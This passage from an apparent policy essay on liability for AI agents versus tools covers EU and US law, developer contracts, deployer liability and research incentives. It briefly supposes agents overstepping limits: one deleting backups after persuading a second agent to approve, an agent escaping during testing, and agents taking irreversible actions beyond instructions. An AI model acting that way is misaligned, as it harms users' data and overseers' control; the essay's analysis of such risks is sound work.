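Member states may keep existing laws that exclude the defence if they notify the European Commission by December 9, 2026. Two law firms have tracked the states' plans. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) covers Finland, Hungary and Germany, and Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) adds four countries whose draft laws keep the defence.

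| Country | What happens to the defence | Can an AI developer use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Finland | Excluded for all products | No |
| Hungary | Limited for medicines | Yes |
| Germany | Excluded for genetic engineering | Yes |
| Czech Republic, Denmark, Netherlands, Sweden | Kept | Yes |

Luxembourg excluded the defence for all products under the old directive, but Reed Smith found no public sign of a new law there. Several countries are late with their new laws. Germany's parliament passed its law on October 8, while Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament by December 4, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026).

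A state can also introduce a new exclusion, but it must limit the exclusion to specific categories of products, justify it by public interest, and make it no broader than necessary. It must also notify the Commission and then wait up to six months. Highly autonomous AI might qualify. In the running example, a country that dropped the defence for agents and kept it for tools would raise the gap for ordinary harms from $0.02 billion to $0.82 billion. That would be a modest form of graded liability within existing EU law. Neither law firm reports that any country has proposed it.

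The Commission proposed a second law for AI, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. The proposal would have made fault easier to prove under national law, partly by letting courts presume that a developer's breach of duty had caused the AI's harmful output. This could have helped some victims whose losses the product directive leaves out, though the proposal would not have imposed strict liability.

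In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability law, while the center-right said the EU's AI Act was enough. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants the new law to cover testing and development too. The product directive exempts makers from liability for products they have neither put on the market nor put into service, so it probably wouldn't cover an agent that escaped during a test. Stanciuc also reports that Sam Altman has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. This framework is closer to graded liability than anything in the directive, because it depends on what a model can do without a person.

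### Foreseeability in American law

American negligence law reaches a similar result in a different way. A firm has to guard only against the kinds of harm that a reasonable firm would foresee, though it needn't foresee the exact sequence of events, so the outcome can depend on how broadly the court describes the harm. Suppose a company tells an agent to cut its storage costs, and the agent decides that the backups are duplicates, persuades a second agent to approve the change and deletes them. Any developer could have foreseen the harm if the court describes it as an agent deleting something it shouldn't have, but perhaps nobody could have if the description includes the persuasion of the second agent.

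Legal scholars disagree about how much trouble this will cause. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, argue that an agent's behavior is partly random, changes as people use it and adapts to new situations, so courts often can't trace a harmful act back to a human decision. They would replace the search for a cause with strict or no-fault schemes for whole enterprises or sectors. Herbosch thinks existing law needs only adjustments, because courts already handle uncertain causes in medical malpractice, where a patient might not have recovered even with good treatment. That comparison is reassuring for most of today's agents, but he limits his argument to existing and foreseeable systems and leaves out AGI, which Aguirre's strictest tier is meant to cover.

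### Whether a tool counts as a safer design

Product-liability law gives American victims another way to sue. Under the American Law Institute's 1998 *Restatement*, an influential summary of the law, a product's design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced its foreseeable risks and not using that alternative made the product unreasonably unsafe. If a less autonomous version counted as the alternative, this existing rule could push firms toward tools without a new tier of liability.

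Courts compare the harm an alternative would prevent with what it would cost, including any loss of usefulness. In the running example, the tool prevents $0.8 billion of ordinary harm a year. If the $4 billion agent premium roughly reflects how much more useful the agent is, the tool isn't a reasonable alternative. It would be one if the court also counted the catastrophe, because the tool would then prevent $5.75 billion of expected harm. But a plaintiff who lost some files would have to persuade the court to count a disaster that hasn't happened and would mostly hurt other people. Weil's punitive damages face the same difficulty.

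The developer could also argue that a tool is a different product. In *Dreisonstok v. Volkswagenwerk* (1974), a federal appeals court refused to judge the safety of a Volkswagen van by comparing it with an ordinary car. People bought the van for its passenger and cargo space, which the design increased by seating the driver close to the front. If customers buy an agent so that they don't have to do the work themselves, a chatbot may be an equally poor comparison.

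This argument is harder to make when the developer already sells both versions. Anthropic's Claude Code lets users approve each action themselves or leave approval to an automated check, so a plaintiff could point to a less autonomous version that works and has customers. The developer might answer that the user chose the riskier setting. In 1999, New York's highest court accepted a similar answer from a bus maker whose well-informed buyer had declined an optional reversing alarm. The answer is weaker if the agent harmed a stranger, though the victim in the bus case also had no say in the purchase.

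Design law is more likely to add particular checks to an agent than to turn it into a tool. Suppose requiring approval before an agent permanently deletes anything would prevent $0.3 billion of harm a year and cost $0.1 billion in lost usefulness. A plaintiff could easily defend that requirement as a reasonable alternative design, provided people read what they approve. But in Anthropic's experiment, the automated check caught far more dangerous commands than human testers did, so the reasonable alternative to an agent with manual approval might be a more autonomous agent with an automated check.

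The rules also vary by state. In California, where many developers are based, a plaintiff can win by showing that the design caused the injury, unless the maker proves that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The plaintiff therefore doesn't have to come up with a safer agent, but a jury would still weigh the same risks and benefits. Courts have not settled whether AI software is a product, although the judge in the Character.AI case let product-liability claims over the app's design proceed. Illinois's proposed *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act* (2026) would let people sue AI developers for defective design.

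Herbosch suggests avoiding these difficulties by treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, like a cracked bottle from an otherwise sound production line. American law holds producers liable for manufacturing defects however careful they were, and the victim doesn't need to propose another design. When a victim could trace the harm to poor data, agents would lose most of the advantage they get from being unpredictable. The proposal wouldn't help if the data were adequate and the agent still did something nobody expected.

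### Laws that remove or create defences

Since January 2026, California has barred a defence that sounds much like the development-risk defence. Under AB 316, now section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis for legislators, found no case where that argument had succeeded. Air Canada had made a similar argument to a Canadian tribunal, claiming that its chatbot was responsible for its own false promise of a discount. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay the passenger about $812.

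AB 316 still lets a developer present evidence that nobody could have foreseen what its agent would do. TechNet, a technology trade group, and the California Chamber of Commerce had worried that the bill would exclude such evidence, and legislators amended it in September 2025 to clarify which defences would remain. The law does bar the developer from blaming the agent, but that defence matters less, and courts were already rejecting it. If foreseeability removes 80% of the agent's ordinary liability in the running example, AB 316 doesn't restore any of it.

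Other bills would create new defences. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* would protect a developer from liability for "critical harms" if the developer had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly. Critical harms include the death or serious injury of at least 100 people and property damage of more than $1 billion, according to *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026). The Future of Life Institute's model bill would do almost the opposite, imposing strict liability at about the same level of harm.

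The Illinois shield would go further than the development-risk defence, because it would protect a careless developer from liability even for a disaster it could easily have foreseen. In the running example, a firm could then leave the catastrophe out of its calculation entirely. The liability gap would fall to $0.8 billion, from $5.75 billion for a firm that can pay in full or $1.3 billion for a firm with $500 billion, so either firm would build the agent.

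OpenAI supported the bill at first, saying its approach would reduce serious risks while still getting the technology to people and businesses. Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Lior told Munis that proving intent would be very hard when AI was involved, and Weil called the approach "pretty indefensible". *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the Illinois Senate in May 2026 that it did not support the liability shield. Later that month the bill went back to a committee.

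Illinois enacted a law that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and undergo yearly independent audits. It gives victims no new right to sue, and it caps fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The required documents may still matter in other lawsuits, because a developer that has described a danger in its framework will find it hard to tell a court that the danger was unknown.

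A liability shield can also favor tools. The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), for example, would give some developers immunity from civil suits if they disclosed how their models work. Doctors, lawyers and other professionals would still have to check the output and take responsibility for their advice, according to Senator Cynthia Lummis' *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025). A system that advises a professional is usually a tool. If the immunity removed half of the tool's ordinary liability in the running example and none of the agent's, the gap would grow by $0.1 billion. Like Aguirre's exemption for toolmakers, the immunity would weaken the incentive to make the tool accurate.

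### Innovation and the incentive not to look

The evidence that the defence helps innovation is thin. The Fondazione Rosselli, an Italian research institute, concluded in a 2004 study for the European Commission that the defence protects innovation, partly because firms would otherwise spend research money on insurance. The study drew in part on the views of manufacturers and insurers, who benefit from the defence. Finland has long had no such defence, but firms that sell there usually design their products for larger markets, so Finland's experience can't show what would happen if the whole EU dropped it. Mondaq's *Navigating the evolving product liability landscape* says stricter rules might make Irish firms slower to launch new technology, but better protection might make consumers more willing to buy it.

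The defence can also discourage research into risks. Suppose a developer could spend $50 million on a new method for finding faults in its agent. There is a 20% chance that the agent has a fault that would do $1 billion of harm, and the method would find it in time to repair it for $100 million.

| | Expected cost if the firm doesn't look | Expected cost if it looks |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | $200 million | $70 million |
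| Defence succeeds 10% of the time | $180 million | $70 million |
| Defence succeeds 80% of the time | $40 million | $70 million |

Looking for unknown faults costs the firm an expected $70 million, with or without the defence. The research costs $50 million, and a 20% chance of having to pay for a repair adds $20 million. Without the defence, the firm does the research, because not knowing would cost it $200 million. If the defence would succeed more than 65% of the time, the firm is better off not knowing. At the success rates assumed earlier, a toolmaker would do the research but an agent developer wouldn't, even though the unknown faults are in agents.

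Shavell's *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992) also concludes that strict liability without a defence leads firms to study risks whenever the study is worth its cost. Negligence can do the same, but only if courts ask whether the firm did enough research as well as whether it took enough care given what it knew. The law professor Wendy Wagner's *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997) similarly describes how victims have to prove that a chemical made them ill, so a manufacturer that never tests it leaves them with less evidence.

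The EU's objective test removes part of a developer's incentive not to look for faults. If existing methods would have revealed the fault, the defence fails whether or not the developer used them. But a developer can still benefit from not inventing better methods. In most industries, universities and regulators can develop some of these methods. Outsiders can test a closed AI model's behaviour, but usually only the developer can fully examine its internal workings and training data. The developer therefore has unusual influence over what anyone can discover.

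Rivals can weaken that influence. If one developer publishes a new way to find faults, the method becomes part of the state of knowledge for the whole industry, and competitors that ignore it can lose the defence. A developer with a safer agent might publish for that reason, but one whose agent has the same faults as its competitors' would have reason not to.

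## Whether liability on deployers reaches developers

Someone harmed by an AI agent will often sue the deployer, the business using the agent, and may never learn which developer trained the model. Liability can still affect what the developer builds, because a business that expects to pay for an agent's mistakes will pay less for the agent.

A hypothetical bookkeeping firm would pay $100,000 a year for an agent or $70,000 for a tool if it never had to compensate anyone. Either product costs the developer $20,000 a year to supply. On average, the agent does $45,000 of harm to outsiders each year and the tool does $5,000.

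| | Agent | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| Price if the developer is liable | $100,000 | $70,000 |
| Developer's profit after costs and damages | $35,000 | $45,000 |
| Price if the bookkeeping firm is liable | $55,000 | $65,000 |
| Developer's profit after costs | $35,000 | $45,000 |

The developer earns $10,000 more from the tool in both cases, so it would sell the tool whichever company the law made liable. This holds only if the bookkeeping firm knows the risk, has enough money to pay for the harm, and can bargain over the price. If the firm wrongly believes that the agent does only $20,000 of harm a year, it will pay $80,000 for it. The developer then earns $60,000 from the agent and sells it instead of the tool.

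*Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others* (Hay and Spier, 2005) proves a general version of this result for products such as guns and lawnmowers, which can injure people other than the buyer. In the model, manufacturers compete and buyers can see how safe each product is. If buyers can also pay for any harm they do, the best rule is to hold only them liable. They then take proper care, demand the right safety features and buy the right amount. Holding the manufacturer liable instead would give buyers less reason to be careful.

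### Deployers that cannot pay

Many deployers are small companies. Suppose liability for the $5 trillion catastrophe in the running example falls on a deployer with $50 million. At a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000, the expected payment is $50,000 a year instead of $5 billion, so the risk of catastrophe barely lowers what deployers will pay for the agent. Even if they pay for all ordinary harms, the liability gap is only $0.8 billion, so the developer still builds the agent. The developer's own wealth makes no difference because nobody can claim it.

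Hay and Spier propose "residual-manufacturer liability", under which the buyer pays damages until its money runs out and the manufacturer pays the rest. Buyers with few assets will still take too little care, but the manufacturer will invest the right amount in safety, because it and the buyer together pay for the whole harm. A tax on the product or compulsory insurance for buyers could reduce sales to the right level, but neither would by itself lead manufacturers to make safer products.

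In the running example, the deployer would pay the first $50 million and the developer would owe almost all of the $5 trillion. The gap would return to $5.75 billion for a developer that could pay in full, or $1.3 billion for one with $500 billion. Joint and several liability has a similar effect, because victims can collect from the developer whatever the deployer cannot pay.

Residual liability can backfire when the manufacturer can't tell careful buyers from careless ones. For example, a market might have 100 careful deployers and 100 careless ones, none with any money to pay damages. Each careful deployer would gain $8,000 a year from an agent and do $1,000 of harm, while each careless one would gain $30,000 and do $19,000 of harm. If competing developers had to pay for the harm and had no other costs, they would charge the average, $10,000. The careful deployers would leave because the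 price exceeded their $8,000 gain. The price would then rise to $19,000, which the careless would still pay. Society's net benefit would fall from $1.8 million a year to $1.1 million. If the careless are instead the first to leave when the price rises, Hay and Spier find that residual liability is better than making only buyers liable.

AI developers may be better placed than gunmakers to avoid this problem. Hay and Spier note that manufacturers usually can't control how people use a product after the sale, whereas employers can supervise and dismiss their workers. A developer that runs its model on its own servers has some of an employer's power, because it can see how customers use the model, charge careless customers more and cut off the worst. If customers download the model and run it themselves, the developer has about as much control as a gunmaker.

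### Deployers that misjudge the model

A deployer with plenty of money may still pay too much for an unreliable product. An earlier version of the model of advisory AI described above, by Obidzinski and Oytana (2022), in *Advisory algorithms and liability rules*, shows how this weakens a developer's reason to spend money on quality. Let *α* be the user's share of the liability, and *ε* the fraction of the risk of error that the user overlooks. In a simple case, where users follow favorable advice without further thought, the developer gains

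1 − *αε*

for each dollar that society gains from better accuracy. Suppose a research program would cost $70 million and prevent $100 million of harm, and users overlook 40% of the risk. If users bear all the liability, the developer gains only $60 million from the research and doesn't do it. If the two sides split the liability equally, the developer gains $80 million and goes ahead. If users overlook nothing, the developer gains the full $100 million whoever is liable.

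Making the developer fully liable, as this seems to suggest, would give users no reason to think before they act. In the model, users consider a decision carefully only if their share of the possible damages exceeds what they expect to gain by going ahead. A user who expects to gain $10,000 from a decision that could do $100,000 of harm must bear more than 10% of the liability. The best split gives the developer as much liability as possible while keeping the user attentive. A negligence rule, which makes the developer liable only if the system's accuracy falls below a set standard, could do better. But Obidzinski and Oytana warn that a court might set the wrong standard, or be unable to tell whether carelessness caused an opaque system's wrong prediction.

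The users in this model make the final decision themselves. Users of an agent have fewer decisions to think about, so there is less reason to keep part of the liability on them.

In Obidzinski and Oytana's model, users notice at least part of any improvement in accuracy. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) studies a case in which customers can't see the developer's investment in accuracy. An operator, such as a doctor or an engineer, decides whether to act on an AI's recommendation. When the AI is unreliable, its recommendation is no better than a coin toss. The operator can pay to check the recommendation, which catches some of these failures.

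If only the operator is liable, it checks when it should, but the developer invests nothing in accuracy and relies on free improvements from outside research, because it owes no damages and customers won't pay extra for an improvement they can't see. If the developer is liable, it invests, but the operator may stop checking. The table shows both cases, calculated with the values De Chiara and colleagues chose for one of their graphs. Combined profit is in arbitrary units and accounts for all the harm.

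| Chance that the AI is reliable before investment | Who is liable | Chance after investment | Does the operator check? | Combined profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Operator | 50% | Yes | 1.12 |
| 50% | Developer | 63% | No | 0.99 |
| 70% | Operator | 70% | Yes | 1.74 |
| 70% | Developer | 80% | No | 1.78 |

Operator liability is slightly better for the less reliable AI, because checking matters more than investment in that case, while developer liability is slightly better for the more reliable one. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that the best rule may change as the technology improves.

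In practice, operator liability wouldn't reduce a developer's investment to zero, because customers can run trials and read test results, and they will pay for reliability that shows up in everyday work. But no trial will reveal a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of catastrophe, so the model's prediction of zero investment is probably close to the truth for that risk. De Chiara and colleagues find that when customers can observe accuracy, operator liability leads to both the right investment and the right amount of checking. Independent tests for catastrophic risks could therefore make liability on deployers more effective.

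De Chiara and colleagues also consider letting operators escape liability if they have checked the AI's work. Operators then check too much. If nobody can prove what a check revealed, and operators care little about their reputations, some will check only to shift the liability. They may find the recommendation unreliable and follow it anyway, so the check, like the approval button described earlier, satisfies the law without making anyone safer.

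### What developers' contracts say

A deployer that has paid a victim may try to recover the money from the developer, but standard contracts let it recover very little. As of November 2026, Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* limit each side's liability to the other to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. They also exclude indirect losses, such as lost profits and data. The limit applies even to negligence and strict product liability, as far as the law allows. If a customer that spends $200,000 a year on the service has to pay a stranger $5 million for harm its agent caused, it could recover at most $200,000 from Anthropic, and perhaps nothing.

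Anthropic offers business customers an indemnity, a promise to defend them and pay if an outsider sues, but it covers only intellectual property claims. It excludes claims that arise from combining the model with another company's technology. The customer must decide where human review is needed. Anthropic's consumer terms make the user responsible for all the actions Claude takes.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, make users of its Dots agents responsible for what the agents do and share on their behalf, including purchases. Users must also provide oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences". OpenAI likewise limits its indemnity for output to intellectual property, and gives none for services still in testing. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, reports that OpenAI's business agreement also caps liability at a year's spending,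 and that the version dated January 2026 made exceptions for gross negligence and wilful misconduct.

If deployers understood the risks and could pay for them, these limits wouldn't change what developers build. The bookkeeping firm would pay less for an agent sold with such a limit. The limits matter when they leave the cost with deployers that underestimate the risks or can't pay for them.

These contracts don't bind third parties, who can still sue the developer. A developer that pays a third party may be able to recover some of the money from its customer. Anthropic's customers, for example, must cover third-party claims over data they supplied or over use that broke Anthropic's usage policy. A law that lets victims collect from developers therefore won't always make developers bear the final cost, although a customer with no money can't reimburse them.

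Developers could choose to accept more liability. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that Microsoft's promise to protect paying customers from copyright claims gave the company a reason to avoid infringement and customers a reason to use the product. A developer that covered its agents' accidents would similarly have a reason to prevent them, and customers could take the promise as evidence that it had done so. Anthropic's and OpenAI's standard indemnities don't cover such accidents.

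### Turning a tool into an agent after the sale

A chat model only produces text, but a deployer can turn it into an agent by adding a program that carries out the model's suggestions, reports the results and asks for the next step. Standards such as the Model Context Protocol, described by Blycha and colleagues, make this easier by setting out how agents connect to outside tools and data. Under rules based on autonomy, someone must then decide whether the law should treat the model's developer as having made a tool or an agent.

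| The tier depends on | Who is strictly liable for the converted agent | What the developer gains from |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer sold | Nobody | Selling a passive model for others to convert |
| What the deployer runs | The deployer | The same, if deployers can't pay for the harm |
| What the model could easily become | The developer, and perhaps the deployer | Preventing conversion, or selling narrower or weaker models |

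If the tier depends on what the developer sold, the developer in the running example can stop selling its agent and instead sell the underlying model to companies that build agents. The same agents end up in use, and the developer keeps much of the agent premium, because agents call the model often and their makers pay for each call. If the tier depends on what the deployer runs, the law puts strict liability on the deployers, but the gap is only $0.8 billion when they have $50 million each. OpenAI's contract similarly makes anyone who builds a customized version of ChatGPT "solely responsible" for the outside services and settings they add.

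Aguirre takes the third approach by requiring that a passive model stay passive even after modest modification. This closes the loophole, but very few capable general models would qualify as tools. A developer that sold only a chat model could be strictly liable for an agent that it neither designed nor sold. The developer would still have a reason to discourage people from converting its model into agents, since it would pay for the harm those agents caused. But if it couldn't prevent conversion cheaply, it would have to make the model narrower or less capable, which would leave people who wanted a powerful passive tool worse off.

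A developer that hosts its own model could try to keep it passive by detecting automated use and cutting off customers who build agents. Its safety case could then describe tests in which outside programmers tried and failed to turn the model into an agent. A developer that lets people download its model can't cut anyone off. If the download is free, the price mechanism also fails, because the price can't fall below zero. Deployers' liability might reduce the number of users, but not the developer's earnings from downloads.

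### Who pays under current law

Courts have begun to decide who is responsible for harm done by AI, but so far they have decided little about the developers of general models. The tribunal in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot case described earlier, held the deployer liable, but the award was far too small to affect what an airline will pay for a chatbot.

*Mobley v. Workday* comes closer to holding a developer liable. A job applicant sued Workday, which supplies software that employers use to screen candidates. According to Blycha and colleagues, in July 2024 a federal court in California allowed a claim that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, in the legal sense of someone who acts on another's behalf. The court didn't decide that Workday had discriminated. The argument also depends on employers having handed part of their hiring to Workday, so it might not apply to the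 developer of a general model that a company like Workday built into its product.

A deployer sued for negligence may argue that it couldn't have predicted what its agent would do. Blycha and colleagues think this argument will usually fail, because agents in published incidents have already exceeded their instructions and taken irreversible actions.

Colorado has passed a statute, SB 26-189, that divides liability between developers and deployers according to their relative fault. It applies to claims under the state's antidiscrimination law over important decisions that an automated system materially influenced (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026). The statute replaces the state's earlier AI act and takes effect on January 1, 2027.

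This gives a developer some direct liability, whoever the victim dealt with. But dividing responsibility by fault may not help if the deployer is bankrupt. Suppose a court awards $1 million and finds the developer 30% at fault and the deployer 70%. If each owes only its own share and the deployer is bankrupt, the victim receives $300,000. Under joint and several liability, the developer would owe the full $1 million. The Colorado rule also covers only discrimination, and it divides liability by fault, not by how autonomous the system was.

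### How jurors divide the blame

When liability depends on fault, what a deployer can expect to pay depends on how jurors divide the blame. In the mock-juror study mentioned in the first section, Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans recruited online to each judge two of four accidents, involving a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and lost data. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. The researchers then told them that an AI system can't bear legal fault and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

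Of the 190 participants whose answers passed attention checks in both cases, 69 (36%) put some blame on the AI in at least one case, for a total of 97 such judgments. In 71 of the 97 (73%), at least part of the AI's blame went to the victim or the user, though jurors who saw the AI as the deployer's product or employee might be expected to transfer all of it to the deployer. Much of the increase for victims and users could be rescaling, since removing one party raises everyone else's percentage. After allowing for that, the researchers still found a shift away from the deployer in 26 of 95 judgments (27%).

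In the manuscript case, three participants each first assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. The table shows their second answers and what the deployer could owe on a loss of $100,000.

| Victim | Deployer | User | Deployer owes if each pays its own share | Most the deployer could owe under joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55% | 35% | $55,000 | $90,000 |
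| 12% | 47% | 41% | $47,000 | $88,000 |
| 25% | 30% | 45% | $30,000 | $75,000 |

Joint and several liability protects the victim when blame moves to a user who can't pay, but not when it moves to the victim. In 23 of the 97 judgments, blame moved to the victim alone.

One participant gave the AI 65% of the fault for the lost data because it had deleted the files without asking, and gave the deployer no separate blame because the company wasn't directly involved. If many jurors reason like this, greater autonomy could reduce a deployer's liability, which is the opposite of what graded liability is meant to do. But a single answer is weak evidence, and the experiment didn't compare more and less autonomous versions of the same product.

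In a final round, the researchers explained the legal rules to participants and showed how their percentages would translate into money. Some participants learned a rule with a sharp threshold, such as one that denies compensation to a victim who is at least 50% at fault. Only 10 of their 258 judgments (3.9%) crossed the threshold, compared with 3 of 131 (2.3%) among participants who hadn't learned such a rule. Joint and several liability therefore probably wouldn't lead many jurors to invent fault by a rich company so that the victim gets paid. But the participants worked alone from short descriptions, whereas real jurors hear evidence from both sides and deliberate together.

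The experiment didn't include a developer separate from the deployer. Nguyen and colleagues assume the two companies would divide the cost by contract, which they think corporations are well placed to negotiate. A large bank may be able to negotiate such a contract, but a small business that accepts Anthropic's standard terms can pass on at most a year's fees to Anthropic, however much of the blame a jury would have assigned to the developer.

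## Whether a price on harm redirects research

A developer that expects to pay for harm may stop selling an agent but keep developing it. In the running example, a firm that sells the tool because of full liability could meanwhile try to make the agent safer in its laboratory. If it halved the chance of catastrophe, the liability gap would fall to $3.25 billion, and the agent would earn $0.75 billion a year more than the tool. At a 10% interest rate, that extra annual profit, starting in about five years, is worth $4.7 billion today. Even if the project had only a 50% chance of success, the firm would be willing to spend up to $2.3 billion on it.

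A pause in sales would be a good outcome in Shavell's model, but Aguirre hopes for an industry that puts its talent and money into tools. A pause doesn't achieve that, because it lasts only until the agent is safe enough, or its market big enough, for revenue to cover the damages.

Much AI research improves both tools and agents. Training a model to write better code, for example, improves a chatbot's answers and a coding agent's work. Suppose a training project costs $1 billion and would add $1.1 billion to the value of a firm's tools and $2 billion to the value of its agents. The firm would fund the project even if it never expected to sell an agent, and it would still have a better agent at the end. Liability would stop the project only if the value added to tools were less than the cost.

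### Why research favors the technology that is ahead

Economists have studied a similar problem in energy. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) models an economy that uses a clean input and a dirty one, such as renewable power and fossil fuel. In each period, scientists choose which of the two to work on. A successful scientist improves a machine by a fixed percentage and profits from it for one period. Later scientists start from the improved machine.

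Three things determine which field pays better. The less advanced field's product is scarcer, which raises its price and attracts research there. But the more advanced field has a larger market, and the same percentage improvement is worth more on a better machine. If the two fields' products are close enough substitutes, these two advantages outweigh the higher price. All research then goes to the dirty field if it starts far enough ahead, and its lead grows.

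Let *C* and *D* be the quality of clean and dirty technology, *α* the share of income that goes to machines, and *ε* the elasticity of substitution. An *ε* of 3 means that a 1% change in relative prices shifts relative demand by 3%. If success is equally likely in both fields, and the government taxes the dirty input at a rate *τ*, then for each dollar that dirty research earns, clean research earns roughly

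(*C* / *D*)^[(1 − *α*)(*ε* − 1)] × (1 + *τ*)^*ε*

Treating tools as the clean input and agents as the dirty one gives a rough idea of how large a charge on agents would have to be. The table uses the paper's values of one third for *α* and 3 or 10 for *ε*.

| Quality of tools relative to agents | Tool research earns, per dollar from agent research (*ε* = 3) | Charge on agents that closes the gap (*ε* = 3) | Tool research earns (*ε* = 10) | Charge that closes the gap (*ε* = 10) |
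|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 87 cents | 5% | 53 cents | 7% |
| 75% | 68 cents | 14% | 18 cents | 19% |
| 50% | 40 cents | 36% | 2 cents | 52% |

In the earlier middle case, liability for autonomy came to 0.9% of a developer's agent revenue. With *ε* at 3, a charge that small would shift research toward tools only if tools were already about 98% as good as agents. If they were half as good, the charge would have to be 36%, or about $12 billion a year on agent revenue of $34 billion. Nobody has measured *ε* or relative quality for agents and tools, so these figures are only illustrative, but they suggest that a charge can be large enough for a developer to object to and far too small to change its research.

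A research subsidy can replace part of the charge on agents. When tools are half as good and *ε* is 3, a 10% charge would be enough to redirect research if the government also raised the profit from tool research by about 90%. Acemoglu and colleagues favor this combination. The tax addresses the harm that the dirty technology does now, while the subsidy rewards clean researchers for progress that later researchers will build on. A tax used for both purposes makes today's products more expensive than their harm justifies. In one calibration in the accepted manuscript, a carbon tax alone has to start 40 times higher than a carbon tax combined with a research subsidy. The tax in the combined policy is very low, so this ratio makes the difference seem larger than it is.

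The subsidy can be temporary if the two inputs are close substitutes, because clean technology attracts research without help once it is far enough ahead. Delay is harmful, however, because the dirty technology's lead keeps growing. With *ε* at 10 and very little discounting of the future, a ten-year delay does as much harm as cutting everyone's consumption by 8.5%. If the same is true of AI, a liability rule that would have redirected research in 2023 may be too weak now that agents bring in tens of billions of dollars.

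Agents and tools are substitutes in some jobs and complements in others. A programmer can use either to change a program. But an agent that does biology may use a tool like AlphaFold, and a better AlphaFold then makes the agent more valuable. In the model, a temporary subsidy has no lasting effect on the direction of research when the two inputs are complements.

The baseline model also assumes that progress in one field doesn't help the other. That is reasonable for coal and solar panels, but it describes AI poorly, because the same AI model can power both tools and agents. These spillovers keep tools from falling as far behind while most research goes to agents, but they also mean that money spent on tools will keep improving agents.

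Another version of the model may fit better. In it, research can make a machine either more productive or less polluting, and there is no separate clean machine to replace it. The subsidy for cleaner research then has to be permanent, and it slows growth. This version resembles an industry that makes its agents safer rather than replacing them with tools.

### Choosing between technologies whose harms are uncertain

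In the energy model, everyone knows which technology is dirty. Joshua Gans drops that assumption in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (2024). In his model, each of two technologies has the same chance of being harmful, at most 50%, and people learn whether a technology is harmful only by using it. A harmful technology isn't worth using after one step of progress, but it is after two, because its benefits then exceed the harm.

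Suppose each step of progress is worth $10 billion and a harmful technology does $14 billion of harm. Agents have advanced one step and turned out to be harmful. Tools haven't advanced yet and may be harmful. Another step would make agents worth $20 billion minus $14 billion, or $6 billion. A first step would make tools worth $10 billion minus the expected harm. If the chance that tools are harmful exceeds about 29%, they would be worth less than $6 billion, and society should put more than half its researchers on agents. Gans calls this doubling down on the harmful technology.

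The result shows that the harmfulness of agents isn't enough to settle where research should go. One also needs a view about how harmful tools are, and about whether further research could make agents worth their harm. The result doesn't refute Aguirre, who would put the chance that tools are seriously harmful well below 29%. Below that level, the same model assigns most researchers to tools.

Gans then compares four policies for a technology that has proved harmful. A ban on research does worst, because people keep using the existing version. A ban on use does better, a tax equal to the harm does at least as well as the ban on use, and liability does at least as well as the tax. This tax applies only to proven harm, so the other technology, whose harm is unproven, goes untaxed and attracts too many researchers. Liability also affects the unproven technology, because its users expect to pay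 if it turns out to be harmful. Aguirre's exemption for careful toolmakers loses some of this advantage, because they would not pay for the harm their tools still cause.

Gans finds that if a regulator could charge for all expected harm, including harm not yet proven, the charge alone could direct research correctly, under a special assumption about how research effort leads to success. Acemoglu and colleagues would add a subsidy. The difference comes largely from how long the models run. Gans's has only two periods, so nobody builds on the research done in the second. AI research is more like the energy research in Acemoglu and colleagues' model, which goes on indefinitely and in which a scientist ignores what an advance is worth to everyone who comes later.

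Some of Gans's other assumptions also favor liability. He caps damages at the value the technology produces, which in his model covers at least half the harm. The firm in the running example, with $500 billion, could pay only a tenth of the damage from a catastrophe. Gans notes that if the harm exceeds what even two steps of progress are worth, nobody should use a technology that has proved harmful, and the case for bans becomes stronger. People who expect advanced agents to cause a catastrophe would say the harm is that large.

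Learning whether a technology is harmful is also much easier in the model than in reality. In the model, if a technology has a 40% chance of being harmful and half the economy uses it for one period without trouble, the chance falls to 25%. If the whole economy does, it falls to zero. In reality, a year of safe use is almost no evidence against a yearly 1-in-1,000 risk of catastrophe, so the first clear evidence might be the catastrophe itself.

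In Gans's model, researchers and customers can switch technologies for free, but his history of nuclear power suggests that they often can't. The US Navy chose light-water reactors for its submarines, and private companies followed, although heavy-water reactors initially had lower running costs and were probably safer. By the time the public became alarmed about safety, other designs were less developed.

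### Making the same product safer

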